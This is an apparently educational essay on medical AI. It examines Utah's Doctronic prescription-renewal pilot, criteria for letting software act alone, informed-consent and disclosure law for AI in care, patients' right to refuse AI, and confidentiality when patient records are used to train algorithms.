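- **Option A** would require the patient's health record before any AI renewal, or else a free video appointment with a clinician.
- **Option B** would require Doctronic to recommend one of these, but patients could decline both and give a reason.
- **Option C** would change nothing.

The office recommends option B. It argues that many ordinary renewals are also made with little information. Utah's pharmacists, for example, can supply an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the amount last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. The office concedes that a pharmacist may know the patient, and that missing information matters most in long-term illness. But it argues that a strict rule would exclude many people, because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It also says the approved list leaves out the drugs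 for which a full record matters most, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring.

Option A would let people without a doctor use the free video appointment, which weakens the point about access. These patients would lose some convenience, and Doctronic would need more clinicians, but only patients who refused both alternatives would be turned away.

The claim about the list is hard to reconcile with the drugs on it, which include levothyroxine, a thyroid drug whose dose doctors set by blood test, and metformin, for which the memo itself says kidney results are relevant. The memo also proposes that Doctronic drop flecainide, and that patients have recent blood tests on file for three drugs that prevent clots and for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. Based on those proposals, a better rule than any of the three options would be to require a recent result for each drug that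 needs one and let patients renew the others without a record.

### Results to September 2026

The state published the first five months of results in May. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that doctors mostly agreed with the software, but that the sample was small and the doctors worked for Doctronic. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project later obtained figures for January to September, which the public radio station KUER published on 22 October. According to Nonalgorithmic, patients made 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and had safety concerns.

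The AI therefore completed at most about a quarter of requests. That figure is little help in judging how well the software recognises a difficult case. The software may be suitably cautious, but some of the other patients may have given up or asked for a drug that wasn't on the list.

Doctors had safety concerns about 13 renewals, or roughly 2% if they reviewed about 600. Some of these concerns may have been mild. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the pilot, every disagreement so far was rated "minor-to-moderate" risk or lower. But in the final phase, doctors will review only 5 to 10% of renewals, so they would expect to see about one of those 13, and only after the patient's pharmacy had received it.

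Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. The absence of adverse events is weak evidence of safety. Even if the company had followed up all 600 patients and found none harmed, the true rate of harm could plausibly be as high as one in 200. The company may also not hear about patients who go to hospital elsewhere. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the results for the state.

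These figures also come mostly or entirely from cases that a doctor checked first. Deseret News (2026) reported in April that the software had to complete 250 refills in each of the nine drug classes to leave the first phase. It had completed fewer than 600 in total by September, so it could have reached 250 in at most two classes. The results therefore don't show whether patients are safe when no doctor checks the software's decisions.

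They also don't show whether the service improves anyone's health. The argument for it is that people who run out of medicine get ill, and some can't easily see a doctor. The state could test this by offering the service to a randomly chosen half of the people who ask for it, then comparing how many in each half keep taking their medicine and how many end up in hospital.

### The October 2026 expansion

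In October Utah added pilots for prescription renewals, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, along with outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Four companies now have pilots: Doctronic, Legion Health, Nolla Health and August AI. Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

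A Utah pilot allows Nolla's software to write a patient's first prescription for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review and a price starting at $4.99 a month. Doctors must review every case for now, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). A first prescription is a bigger step than a renewal because no clinician has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug. The risk depends heavily on which drugs the software can prescribe. A patient can stop using a cream that irritates her skin, but isotretinoin, a drug for severe acne, can cause serious birth defects.

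Legion Health's pilot covers renewals of some psychiatric drugs. A psychiatric patient's own account may be least reliable when it matters most, since someone becoming manic may report feeling better than ever. Michelle Mello, the Stanford law professor, considers most of Doctronic's drugs low risk, but she warned in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that approving one use of AI can quickly lead to much wider use than anyone intended. Utah moved from renewals to first prescriptions within a year, which suggests she was right to worry, though the state did approve the new use separately.

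### Criteria for delegation

These cases suggest several questions to ask before letting software act alone. Is the task narrow, and can someone check whether the software was right? How much harm would a mistake do, and could anyone undo it? Does the software have the data it needs? How much does the decision depend on the patient's values? Will the software pass difficult cases to a person? What care would the patient get without the software?

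A system that only answers yes or no can still have a broad task. IDx-DR looks for one disease, so a single trial could test it. Doctronic's software decides only whether to renew a prescription, but it does so for 192 items and dozens of conditions, and good results for an allergy tablet aren't evidence that it handles a blood thinner well. Reviewing each drug class separately only partly solves this, since a class can include drugs as different as amlodipine and flecainide. Narrow software also misses problems outside its task. For example, IDx-DR won't detect glaucoma, which an eye specialist looking for retinopathy might notice.

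Some outputs are much easier to check than others. A second expert can grade an eye photograph the same afternoon, but harm from a prescription renewal may appear weeks later, at a hospital where the staff have never heard of Doctronic. The agreement requires the company to report only harm it becomes aware of.

Delegation is safer when any harm can be reversed, but this can't be a strict requirement. An implanted defibrillator shocks the heart without anyone's approval, and a shock can't be undone. Doctors implant it anyway because a patient with a lethal heart rhythm would die before help arrived. Deciding whether to delegate therefore means weighing the harm from a wrong action against the harm from waiting. The same is true of prescription refills, since a patient who runs out of a blood thinner may have a stroke.

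Missing data is harder to make up for, because it can also keep the system from recognising that it should hand over a case. Jaiswal and colleagues write that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see". Somebody must also be available to take over. Doctronic has doctors available by video, but a hospital that cut its night staff because the software handled most cases might have nobody free for the rest.

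Software that is worse than a good doctor can be justified if the patient would otherwise get no better care. Mello argues that Utah's pilot deserves serious consideration because many patients face physical or financial barriers to seeing a doctor. But this argument needs a limit. If software only has to match the care people get now, a state with a poor health service can justify poor software. Utah could also improve the alternatives, for example by letting pharmacists renew more drugs. And automated renewals may make care worse. Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes Mello's concern that patients who no longer visit a doctor for a prescription miss a chance for preventive care.

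### A refill, a cancer diagnosis and life support

The table applies these questions to three decisions.

| | Renewing a blood pressure drug | Diagnosing lung cancer | Withdrawing life support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | Yes, for one drug | Fairly, for one type of image | No |
| Checkable outcome | Partly, if somebody follows the patient up | Yes, by biopsy or follow-up | Hardly, because the patient dies |
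| Reversible harm | Usually | Often not | No |
| Sufficient data | Not if it needs recent test results | Often, though history and older films can matter | Rarely, as the patient's wishes may be unknown |
| Dependence on values | Low | Low for the diagnosis, higher for the threshold | Very high |
| Reliable handover | Only if the warning signs reach the software | For uncertain cases, but not for confident errors | Little use, as clinicians are already there |
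| Care otherwise | Anything from a regular doctor to nobody | A specialist, perhaps after a wait | Clinicians and family, usually with time to think |

A refill is a good candidate for delegation if the drug is low-risk and its safety doesn't depend on a test. The patient has already chosen the treatment with a clinician and is asking to continue it. Mrs Dunn's amlodipine would qualify only if the software had a recent blood pressure reading, which she could get at a pharmacy. A clinician should stay involved in blood thinner refills until the software has the patient's test results and doctors have reviewed far more than 250 renewals of that type of drug.

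When screening for cancer, a hospital could let software report normal results while clinicians still review positive ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 people who have an X-ray, the model flags 108 and leaves 892, one of whom has cancer. A radiologist who spent two minutes on each of those 892 films would need about 30 hours and would find at most one cancer. If patients are waiting weeks for a reading, she would probably do more good by spending those hours on the 108 flagged films. A hospital could reasonably let software file the clearest films as normal, provided that the hospital rereads a random sample and follows patients up.

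A positive diagnosis differs from a negative one because it can lead to surgery or chemotherapy. Positive diagnoses are also far less common, so having a specialist confirm all of them takes much less work. That check would stop being worthwhile if trials showed that specialists did more harm than good by overruling the software. Even then, a person would need to discuss the result and the options with the patient.

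Withdrawing life support is a poor candidate for delegation by almost every criterion. Suppose Mrs Dunn is on a ventilator after her stroke and software gives her a 3% chance of regaining consciousness. If the hospital withdraws treatment from everyone below 5%, nearly all of them will die, and the software will look accurate even if some would have recovered with continued treatment. Even a correct prognosis wouldn't settle whether to withdraw treatment, because people differ on whether they would want to take a 3% chance.

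Software might one day predict a ventilated patient's recovery and wishes better than her doctors and husband can. They would then have a strong reason to follow its advice, but little reason to let it act alone. The ventilator keeps her alive while they check the prediction, so a day's delay usually does little harm compared with ending the life of someone who wanted to live. Delay does matter if she is suffering or another patient needs the bed, but a clinician can deal with either within hours.

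## Informed consent: what patients must be told and may refuse

Mrs Dunn can refuse a CT scan whether a doctor or software recommended it, but her answer means little if she doesn't understand the decision. Informed consent is a patient's voluntary agreement to care after being told what matters to the choice. If her doctor proposes a needle biopsy, he must explain why, warn her that the needle can collapse her lung, and describe the alternatives.

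Consent to treatment is separate from consent to the use of data. A patient who agrees to a biopsy hasn't agreed to let a software company keep her images. A hospital can often use a patient's data without her consent, but it may not legally operate on a competent adult without consent. A form that covers both treatment and data use with one signature makes it hard to know what the patient agreed to.

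### What counts as material

In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a surgeon had not told a young man with back pain that an operation carried a risk of paralysis. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that doctors must disclose material risks. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position "would be likely to attach significance to" it when deciding whether to have the treatment. An older rule requires doctors to disclose only what a reasonable doctor customarily would. According to *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2020), US states are about evenly divided between the two rules, and some require informed consent only for surgery and other invasive procedures.

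The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar test in *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, which meant a 9 to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her doctor didn't mention this, partly because she thought that women who knew would choose a caesarean. The baby was born with severe disabilities. The court held that a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would attach significance to it. Doctors must also describe reasonable alternatives, but in *McCulloch v. Forth Valley* (2023) the court let doctors use their professional judgement to decide which alternatives are reasonable.

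Both tests are mainly about the risks of a treatment, so they don't clearly require doctors to disclose the use of AI in itself. If the X-ray software misses no more cancers than a radiologist, using it adds no risk to disclose. Even if Mrs Dunn told her doctor that she distrusts computers, her distrust is not a risk of the treatment. Her case would be much stronger if the software were known to miss more cancers on the type of machine that took her X-ray.

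The reliability of a finding can matter more to Mrs Dunn than its source. In the earlier example, only nine of the 108 people flagged had cancer. If the flag is the only reason for a biopsy, she needs to know that her chance of having cancer is about 8%. She would need to know the same if a radiologist with that record had flagged the film.

### Cohen's argument against a general duty

Cohen, a Harvard law professor, concludes that US doctors will rarely be liable for not telling patients that AI helped form a recommendation. No court had settled the question when he wrote, so he reasons by analogy. In the simplest analogy, the software is one more input to the doctor's thinking. A doctor who recommends surgery may draw on medical school lectures, journal articles and her last 30 patients, and no court expects her to list them.

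One reply is that an opaque model is more like a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers, and a patient would certainly want to know if her doctor had consulted one. Cohen answers that a doctor can have good evidence that a model works even if nobody can explain how, but has no reason to think the toy works. Doctors similarly rely on a regulator's approval of a drug without knowing the details of the trials. This suggests that disclosure matters most when nobody has properly tested the software.

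Other court decisions offer patients somewhat better analogies, though Cohen has doubts about each.

| Case | What the doctor failed to disclose | When it might apply to AI | Cohen's doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983) | That a different surgeon would operate | The doctor adopts the software's answer automatically | Such cases concern surgery, and seldom diagnosis |
| *Moore v. Regents* (1990) | A plan to profit from the patient's cells | The hospital uses the software to cut costs | Hospitals ideally adopt AI to help patients |
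| *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (1996) | How little experience the surgeon had | The software lets a generalist do a specialist's work | Most courts reject a duty to disclose inexperience |

A patient who asks is in a stronger position. If Mrs Dunn asked whether software had read her film and the doctor falsely said no, she might have a claim.

In the US, she would still generally have to show that the undisclosed risk came about and that she, or a prudent person in her position, would have decided differently if told. Suppose the software missed her cancer and nobody had told her it was being used. Most people who knew about the software would still have had the X-ray, so she would probably do better to sue for negligence. But Cohen and Slottje (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and the Law of Informed Consent*, describe the law as uncertain and suggest building on shared decision-making, in which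 doctor and patient decide together.

Some critics think the doctrine leaves patients uninformed about real risks. Kiener (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine and the disclosure of risks*, argues that doctors must sometimes disclose the risks of cyberattack, of systematic bias, and of a mismatch between the AI's assumptions and the patient's situation. For treatment decisions, the argument for disclosing the mismatch is the most persuasive. Ranking treatments by five-year survival presupposes a goal that Mrs Dunn doesn't share, and she can't correct for that unless somebody tells her.

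Khiara Bridges argues in *Race in the Machine* (2024) that it is unjust for law and ethics to excuse doctors from telling people of colour about a technology that probably encodes centuries of unequal care. Cohen discusses a US algorithm that used the cost of patients' past care to estimate how ill they were, and so underestimated the needs of Black patients. He points out that doctors and hospitals couldn't have disclosed this bias because they didn't know about it until researchers found it. He would rather have regulators check for bias before a product is sold. That seems right for hidden bias, but once a hospital knows that its software does worse for some patients, it should tell them.

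In *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2025), Hatherley goes further than Cohen and rejects even an ethical duty to disclose. He warns that mandatory disclosure could help doctors, hospitals and developers avoid accountability for misusing these systems. A participant in the pilot survey *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* similarly worried that professionals would use consent to shift responsibility onto patients. These concerns are a good argument against treating a signed form as a defence, but a doctor can tell a patient about AI without asking her to accept the blame for its errors.

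### What patients want to know

Surveys can partly answer whether a reasonable patient would care about AI. Jodyn Platt and colleagues asked about 2,000 US adults whether they would want to be notified about AI in their care. Healio's *Most patients want to be notified about use of AI* (2024) reports that 63% said this was "very true" of them. On average, respondents wanted to be told about AI more than people in an earlier survey wanted to be told about the use of their health information or tissue samples, according to Psychiatric News (2024).

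Patients can want to be told about AI without objecting to its use. In *Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, a survey at one US centre, a large majority of respondents thought medical centres should disclose their use of FDA-cleared AI to patients, and most wanted to be able to opt out. But half were neutral about going to a facility that used AI, and many preferred AI if it might find a disease that doctors would otherwise miss.

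Patients may also want to know something without finding it relevant to a decision, and the legal test requires relevance. Park (2024) came closer to that test by asking 1,000 people in South Korea how important various facts would be in deciding whether to accept a treatment. Information about the AI tool mattered more to them than the equivalent information about a human radiologist whom the doctor had consulted, and at least as much as the treatment's short-term effects, which doctors routinely disclose. In a US experiment by Robertson and colleagues (2023), about 2,500 people chose between a human doctor and an AI clinic for a diagnosis, and 53% chose the doctor. With choices so evenly split, a court could hardly call the difference between the two trivial.

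These were hypothetical choices, and the AI clinic replaced the doctor instead of advising one. Attitudes also vary by country. Cohen cites a 2017 survey of more than 11,000 people in which 69% of Nigerians but only 27% of Britons said they would let a robot perform major surgery on them if studies showed it did better than a doctor. He adds that people's views depend on how common they think medical AI is, and so partly on whether the law already requires doctors to mention it. Surveys alone therefore can't settle the legal standard.

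Telling people that AI was involved in medical advice can reduce their trust in it. In two experiments, Reis and colleagues (2024) showed 2,280 people identical medical advice labelled as coming from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor using AI. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when the label mentioned AI, even if a doctor was also involved. Cavalier and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect among 1,455 people who read replies to patients' messages. They were slightly less satisfied when told that AI had written a reply, but more than three-quarters were satisfied whatever they were told. Neither study measured how patients react when they find out later that AI was used without their knowledge.

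If a label saying that an AI wrote a message makes a patient trust it less, that can help or harm the patient. A more sceptical patient may notice that the message mentions the wrong lung, but may also ignore good advice.

### Mello's framework

Doctors don't usually tell patients when they use software to read heart traces or consult online summaries, though both affect treatment. Mello and colleagues asked in JAMA in 2025 whether AI should be treated differently, and they think many patients would see their care differently if they knew AI had guided it. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) quotes their evidence from recent surveys, in which 60% of US adults were uncomfortable with their doctor relying on AI and only a third trusted health systems to use it responsibly.

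According to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, whether doctors should tell patients about an AI tool depends on the risk of physical harm from the tool and how far the patient could act on the information. Disclosing every tool, it says, would be impractical and could overwhelm patients and erode their trust. The table applies these factors to four uses of AI.

| Use | Risk of physical harm | What the patient could do if told | Sensible response |
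|---|---|---|---|
| A sepsis alert that a doctor checks | High | Very little at 3 a.m. | No individual notice |
| Software that reads a chest X-ray | Moderate to high | Mention an old infection, or ask for another reading | Notify |
| A chatbot's message about a test result | Depends on the result | Read it carefully and call the clinic | Notify in the message itself |
| A prescription refill that no doctor approves | Depends on the drug | Go to a doctor instead | Seek consent |

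Clinicians would still have to tell Mr Hale about the antibiotics and fluid that the sepsis alert led to, and he could refuse them. The table only suggests that interrupting his care to discuss the alert would do him little good. The hospital should still say publicly that it uses the alert, since Mello and colleagues want organisations to be open about their tools and to involve patients in overseeing them, even when clinicians need not tell patients at the bedside.

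The refill falls outside the framework's intended scope, because Mello and colleagues wrote about tools that a person oversees. A scheme by Rose and Shapiro, which Kusterbeck reported for Relias Media, does cover it. They also distinguish between formal consent, notification alone and neither, and give more weight to how independently the software acts. They argue that software that only informs a clinician is much like existing decision support, but that software that makes its own decisions calls for more notification or consent.

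A weakness of Mello's second factor is that hospitals partly control it. Mrs Dunn can act on knowing that software read her film if a radiologist is available to read it again. If the hospital stops offering a second reading, she has less use for the information and, under the framework, the hospital has less reason to tell her. It would be better to ask what she could do if the hospital offered the alternatives it could reasonably afford.

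### Zhang's four types of AI

Chinese law already distinguishes two levels of disclosure. Under Article 1219 of the Civil Code, doctors must always explain a patient's condition and treatment. For surgery and for special examinations or treatments, they must also explain the risks and alternatives and obtain explicit consent. "Special" includes anything risky, experimental or very expensive. *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* (Zhang, 2026) points out that China's device rules classify AI mainly by risk, the maturity of the algorithm and whether it supports decisions, so doctors can't use them to work out what to tell patients about it. Zhang proposes sorting AI into four types that would determine what doctors should tell patients.

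| Type | Example | What the doctor must tell the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Software that transcribes speech | Nothing special |
| Advisor | Software that assesses a stroke scan | That AI was involved, and why the doctor followed or rejected it |
| Collaborative | An intensive care system that proposes a drug dose and gives it once the doctor confirms | How the doctor and AI reach decisions together, and what is uncertain |
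| Autonomous | A surgical robot that works alone within limits | That AI will act by itself, for which the patient must give specific authorisation |

This is a proposal, not current law. Its requirements for the X-ray and the refill are mostly the same as those in Mello's framework, but it would require more for the sepsis alert, because Zhang's duties depend on the software's role, not on what the patient could do with the information. It would also require doctors to give reasons. Mrs Dunn's doctor would have to tell her why he disagreed with a low score, which would help her judge his advice. Zhang concedes that doctors who fear lawsuits may recite so much technical detail that patients can't follow it.

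The weakest part of Zhang's proposal is its link to liability. Zhang would make the patient primarily responsible for any harm if autonomous AI stays within what the patient authorised and the doctor has explained it properly. The developer would pay only in proportion to its fault. Suppose Mrs Dunn authorises automatic refills, and the software renews her blood pressure tablets when her pressure is already too low. She agreed to a risk she could not control, while the developer could have required a recent reading before each renewal. Making her bear most of the cost would turn consent into the kind of shield that Hatherley fears.

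### Disclosure laws in Texas, California and elsewhere

Some lawmakers have required disclosure without waiting for courts to decide what is material. Texas has two such laws. One of them, Senate Bill 1188, has been in force since September 2025. It lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they act within their licence, review the records the AI creates and tell patients they use it. Repeat offenders can lose their licence, according to TMLT's *New AI disclosure requirements for physicians passed into Texas law*.

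House Bill 149 added a broader duty in January 2026. Providers must tell patients or their representatives about AI used in relation to the patient's care by the day they first provide the service or, in an emergency, as soon as reasonably possible. The notice must be conspicuous and in plain language, but it can be a link to a web page, as AGG's *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients* explains. The law defines AI so broadly that the sepsis alert, the X-ray software and a note-writing tool would all count.

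A hospital could probably comply with one general notice at registration. Mrs Dunn would learn that the hospital uses AI, but not that AI found the spot in her lung. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* criticises such "front-door consent" because patients rarely read or understand the long forms they get on arrival, and those who won't sign can't be treated at that clinic. Its authors, Kayte Spector-Bagdady and Alex John London, argue that consent can't replace rigorous standards for safe and fair AI.

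California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, is narrower but more immediately useful to patients. It applies when a clinic, hospital or doctor's office uses generative AI to write or speak to patients about clinical matters. The message must state that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. In an online chat, the statement must stay visible throughout. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt, as are messages that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed.

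The exemption for reviewed messages is sensible if the reviewer actually checks them, but when the reviewer misses an error, the patient has no label to make her careful. The law also doesn't cover software that reads an X-ray for a doctor, because that software doesn't communicate with the patient.

Since 2026, California's Assembly Bill 489 has barred AI products from implying that a licensed health professional is giving the advice. Since August 2026, the EU AI Act has required systems that interact directly with people to make clear that they are AI, unless that is obvious. From December 2027, organisations that use AI for purposes the Act specifically lists as high-risk, such as emergency triage, will have to tell the people affected that AI is being used. Utah's agreement with Doctronic also requires disclosure.

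Neither Texas law gives patients a right to care without AI, though TMLT, a malpractice insurer, advises doctors to offer other options to patients who opt out.

### The case for a right to refuse AI

A competent patient can refuse treatment for any reason, including distrust of the software that recommended it. It is less clear whether she can accept the treatment but refuse the software. In Britain, professionals decide how to process samples and which tests to run, so patients may have no right to stop AI from analysing their slides, according to *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement*. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* (2024) finds that neither EU nor Council of Europe law explicitly gives patients a right against automated medical decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR applies only when a decision is solely automated.

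The philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm have argued since 2020 that patients should be able to insist on a diagnosis and treatment plan made entirely by doctors, though not on avoiding all equipment that contains AI. Their reasons include the doctor's role in helping patients work out what they want, the bias and opacity of AI, and reasonable fears about what AI will do to society. In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (2023), they consider these fears the best justification. A citizen who thinks medicine should not depend on AI can act on that view by declining to take part.

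This makes the right unusual, because it would apply even if AI were better for the patient than any doctor. But Ploug and Holm require the objection to be rational, which is odd. Hospitals don't ask whether a Jehovah's Witness has good reasons for refusing blood, and respect for autonomy would support the right without any test of the patient's political views.

Ploug and Holm see drawbacks in a right to refuse AI. A patient who refuses avoids the AI's errors but does nothing to correct them, and she gives up its benefits. As those benefits grow, fewer people will use the right. Ploug and Holm therefore prefer a right to a second opinion, which the health system would have to provide and which could come from another, independent AI. Independence matters because two models that each miss 10% of cancers will both miss only 1% if their errors are unrelated. If they were trained on the same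 images, they may miss the same cancers, and the second opinion would then give false reassurance. A second AI also doesn't help a patient who objects to AI on principle.

### Worse care, cost and inseparable systems

Refusing AI may mean worse care. In the Swedish screening trial, the share of cancers that radiologists found was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI. If 8 of every 1,000 women screened have cancer, then for about one in 1,900 women who refuse AI, screening would miss a cancer that it would have found with AI. A woman is entitled to take that risk, as she is entitled to skip screening, but she should know about it first. Her right to refuse AI doesn't oblige a doctor to give care that he considers harmful.

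How much it costs a hospital to accommodate patients who refuse AI depends on what they ask for. If a hospital takes 50,000 chest X-rays a year and 2% of patients want a reading without AI, reading those films at two minutes each adds about 33 hours of radiologist time a year. Keeping a whole service running without AI is much more expensive. In *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026) distinguish between keeping unwanted AI out of one's care, which often has considerable ethical weight, and demanding that a hospital provide staff and systems for an alternative. They don't think refusal obliges hospitals to maintain a complete parallel service. A hospital has a good reason to decline one patient's request if it delays many others.

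The Hastings Center's *A Patient’s Journey with Medical AI* warns that opting out may become impossible once AI is deeply embedded. Respondents in the PEG-AI survey asked what patients could choose if AI became the standard way to read scans and people lost the skill to do it themselves. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* (2026) concludes that a right to refuse is meaningful only when a clinically reasonable alternative exists. A clinic in Melbourne already turns away people who refuse its AI note-taker, according to Digital Rights Watch's *Regulators must step in to protect patients from AI Scribes* (2026).

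Hospitals can meet many objections without removing all AI. Temsah and colleagues suggest first asking what the patient means by AI and what worries her. If Mrs Dunn is afraid that nobody will look at her film, a radiologist can read it. If she doesn't want a company to keep it, the hospital can address that through its data rules. If she wants a diagnosis that software has not influenced, the hospital has to ask her before the X-ray, because a radiologist who has seen a score of 0.71 can't forget it. If the X-ray machine itself uses AI to sharpen the image, the hospital may have no other machine to offer, and should tell her so while she can still go elsewhere.

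## Confidentiality: when patient records may be used for an algorithm

Mrs Dunn told her family doctor that she drank heavily after her sister died, because she expected it to stay private. This expectation creates the duty of medical confidentiality. People who receive a patient's private information in the course of her care must not disclose it, or use it for anything other than her care, without her agreement or some other legal justification. The duty applies to the doctor, the receptionist who files his letters and the company that stores the hospital's records.

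Privacy is broader than confidentiality, because it is the patient's own interest in controlling what others know about her. A hacker who reads Mrs Dunn's record invades her privacy even though she never confided in him. Data protection law governs how organisations handle personal information, whether or not it is secret. If the hospital records her tumour in the wrong lung, it may break this law, which requires accurate records, without revealing anything to anyone. A use of her record that data protection law allows may still breach her confidence.

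In 1999 the English Court of Appeal let pharmacists sell information about doctors' prescribing to a company called Source Informatics, because the information no longer identified any patient. So in England a developer that trains only on truly anonymous records doesn't breach confidence, but making records anonymous is difficult.

### Implied consent and direct care

Nobody asks Mrs Dunn's permission before a radiologist opens her film or a secretary types her referral. She wants a diagnosis, she knows staff can't make one without seeing her records, and she hasn't objected, so they can reasonably assume she agrees. This is called implied consent. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors, accepts it for direct care on roughly these conditions.

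The same reasoning covers software that scores her film, but it doesn't clearly cover using the film to train software. She knows that somebody has to read the film, so her silence about the radiologist is good evidence that she agrees. But she may be silent about training only because she has never heard of it. The hospital could also diagnose her equally well without training software on her film, so asking for a diagnosis doesn't commit her to helping build a product.

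A hospital might reply that doctors have always learned from their patients. A radiologist who sees Mrs Dunn's tumour may be quicker to spot the next one, and she doesn't need permission to remember it. Care teams also review records to check the quality of their own work, and the GMC lets them rely on implied consent if patients can find out about this and object. The comparison is reasonable for a model that a hospital builds for its own wards, but less convincing when the images go to a company that can copy them, keep them for years and sell the resulting software abroad.

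### A tool that learns from the patient it treats

Some software uses the same record to help treat a patient and to improve its own model. Suppose the X-ray software scores Mrs Dunn's film and collects her biopsy result three weeks later to adjust its model. The hospital could call both uses direct care, since the software is part of her treatment.

We can test that claim by asking whether Mrs Dunn's care would be worse if the software left her record out of training. An insulin pump that adapts to its wearer would work less well without the wearer's data, so training it on that data is direct care. Mrs Dunn's biopsy result arrives after the software has scored her film, so it can't improve that score. Her reading next year might be slightly better, but one film among 200,000 will have contributed very little to the improvement. Training on her result is therefore secondary use, even if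 the same program also scores her film.

The hospital also needs the biopsy result to check whether the software was right. This check resembles an ordinary audit, so a hospital could reasonably rely on implied consent for it, provided it tells patients. It could then ask separately before the manufacturer trains on the result. But if the software automatically sends every result to the manufacturer for training, Mrs Dunn can't accept the scoring and refuse the training. The hospital should settle whether the software can separate the two uses before it signs the contract.

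### Models of consent

A hospital that can't rely on implied consent can ask patients in several ways, or seek approval from a public body instead.

| Model | What the patient controls | Main cost | Who may be missing from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific consent | Each named project | Staff must ask again for every project | People who have moved, died or are too ill to answer |
| Broad consent | Whether to join a programme of future research | Patients can't know all the uses in advance | People who don't volunteer, who are often poorer or sicker |
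| Dynamic consent | Individual uses, with the option to change her mind | A website or app, and patients' time | People who don't go online or stop responding |
| Opt-out | Whether to leave | Telling everyone, and recording refusals | Groups with reasons for distrust |
| Approval without consent | Nothing, unless the body also allows an opt-out | Expert review, and possibly public trust | Few people, apart from those who avoid care |

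Specific consent suits a trial with 300 patients better than a model that needs every X-ray in a hospital. Spending five minutes asking each of 50,000 patients for consent would take staff about 4,200 hours, and they would have to ask again for the next project.

UK Biobank, a store of health data for research, relies on broad consent from about half a million volunteers, only about 5.5% of the around 9.2 million people it invited. These volunteers were less likely to smoke than the general population and tended to live in better-off areas, so a model trained only on their data might underestimate poorer patients' health risks. Volunteers also have to trust the organisation to protect their data. At the end of April 2026, UK Biobank discovered that participants' data were on sale on a consumer website, and it apologised.

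With dynamic consent, Mrs Dunn could use an app to allow university research but refuse commercial training, and change her choices later. If she withdraws consent after a company has trained a model on her film, the company can delete the film but can't easily undo its effect on the model's internal numbers. Retraining the model without one film is expensive, so the company may agree only to leave her film out of the next version.

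An opt-out system includes patients who never think about the question, so the data stay fairly complete, but it is hard to infer that those patients agree. Patients in England can opt out of having their confidential information used for research and planning, but not for direct care. ITPro's *NHS Digital delays patient data-sharing plans as millions opt-out* reports that more than a million people opted out after the NHS announced plans in 2021 to pool family doctors' records, and that the NHS delayed the scheme. About 60,000 more people opted out over four months in 2026. *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the minister, James Frith, linked this to mistrust of Palantir, an American data company that supplies the NHS.

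Public bodies can also approve the use of records without patients' consent. In England and Wales, researchers who need identifiable records and can't practicably obtain consent may apply for approval under section 251 of the NHS Act 2006, which sets aside the duty of confidence for that use. Local NHS bodies also decide who may use data they hold. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) tested a language model on records from a database of 2,125,549 adults in north-west England, after a local data access group approved the study. More than a quarter of these adults lived in the most deprived tenth of areas in England, so the database included many people whom volunteer studies tend to miss.

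The campaign group medConfidential (2026) doubts that refusals do much damage, arguing that a project that failed for lack of 2 to 5% more data would have failed anyway. This is right if the people who refuse are much like everyone else, but not if one group refuses much more often. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 patients have HIV, and 40% of them opt out, compared with 3% of everyone else. Only 3.4% of all patients have opted out, but the training data lack 400 of the 1,000 with HIV, and the condition appears in 0.6% of the remaining records instead of 1%. Ignoring those refusals would correct the figures, but some of the patients might then stop going to the clinic, leaving no later records to use.

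### Whether patients owe their data to future patients

Some ethicists think that patients have a duty to share their records. Mrs Dunn's doctors know how to treat her cancer because they can learn from earlier patients. If she benefits from that knowledge and contributing would be little burden to her, refusing looks like free riding. *An Ethics Framework for a Learning Health Care System* (Faden and colleagues, 2013) lists contributing to better care among patients' obligations. Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian (2016) compare sharing records to an easy rescue, such as pulling a drowning child from a pond when the rescuer would only get wet.

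The weakest part of the argument is the claim that sharing records poses little risk to patients. That is probably true of Mrs Dunn's chest film, but it may not be true for a nurse whose record mentions a psychiatric admission and whose colleagues could recognise her, or for a woman hiding from a violent husband. Defenders can answer that good security keeps the risk low, but patients have to take this on trust, and those who could be harmed most have the strongest reasons to hesitate.

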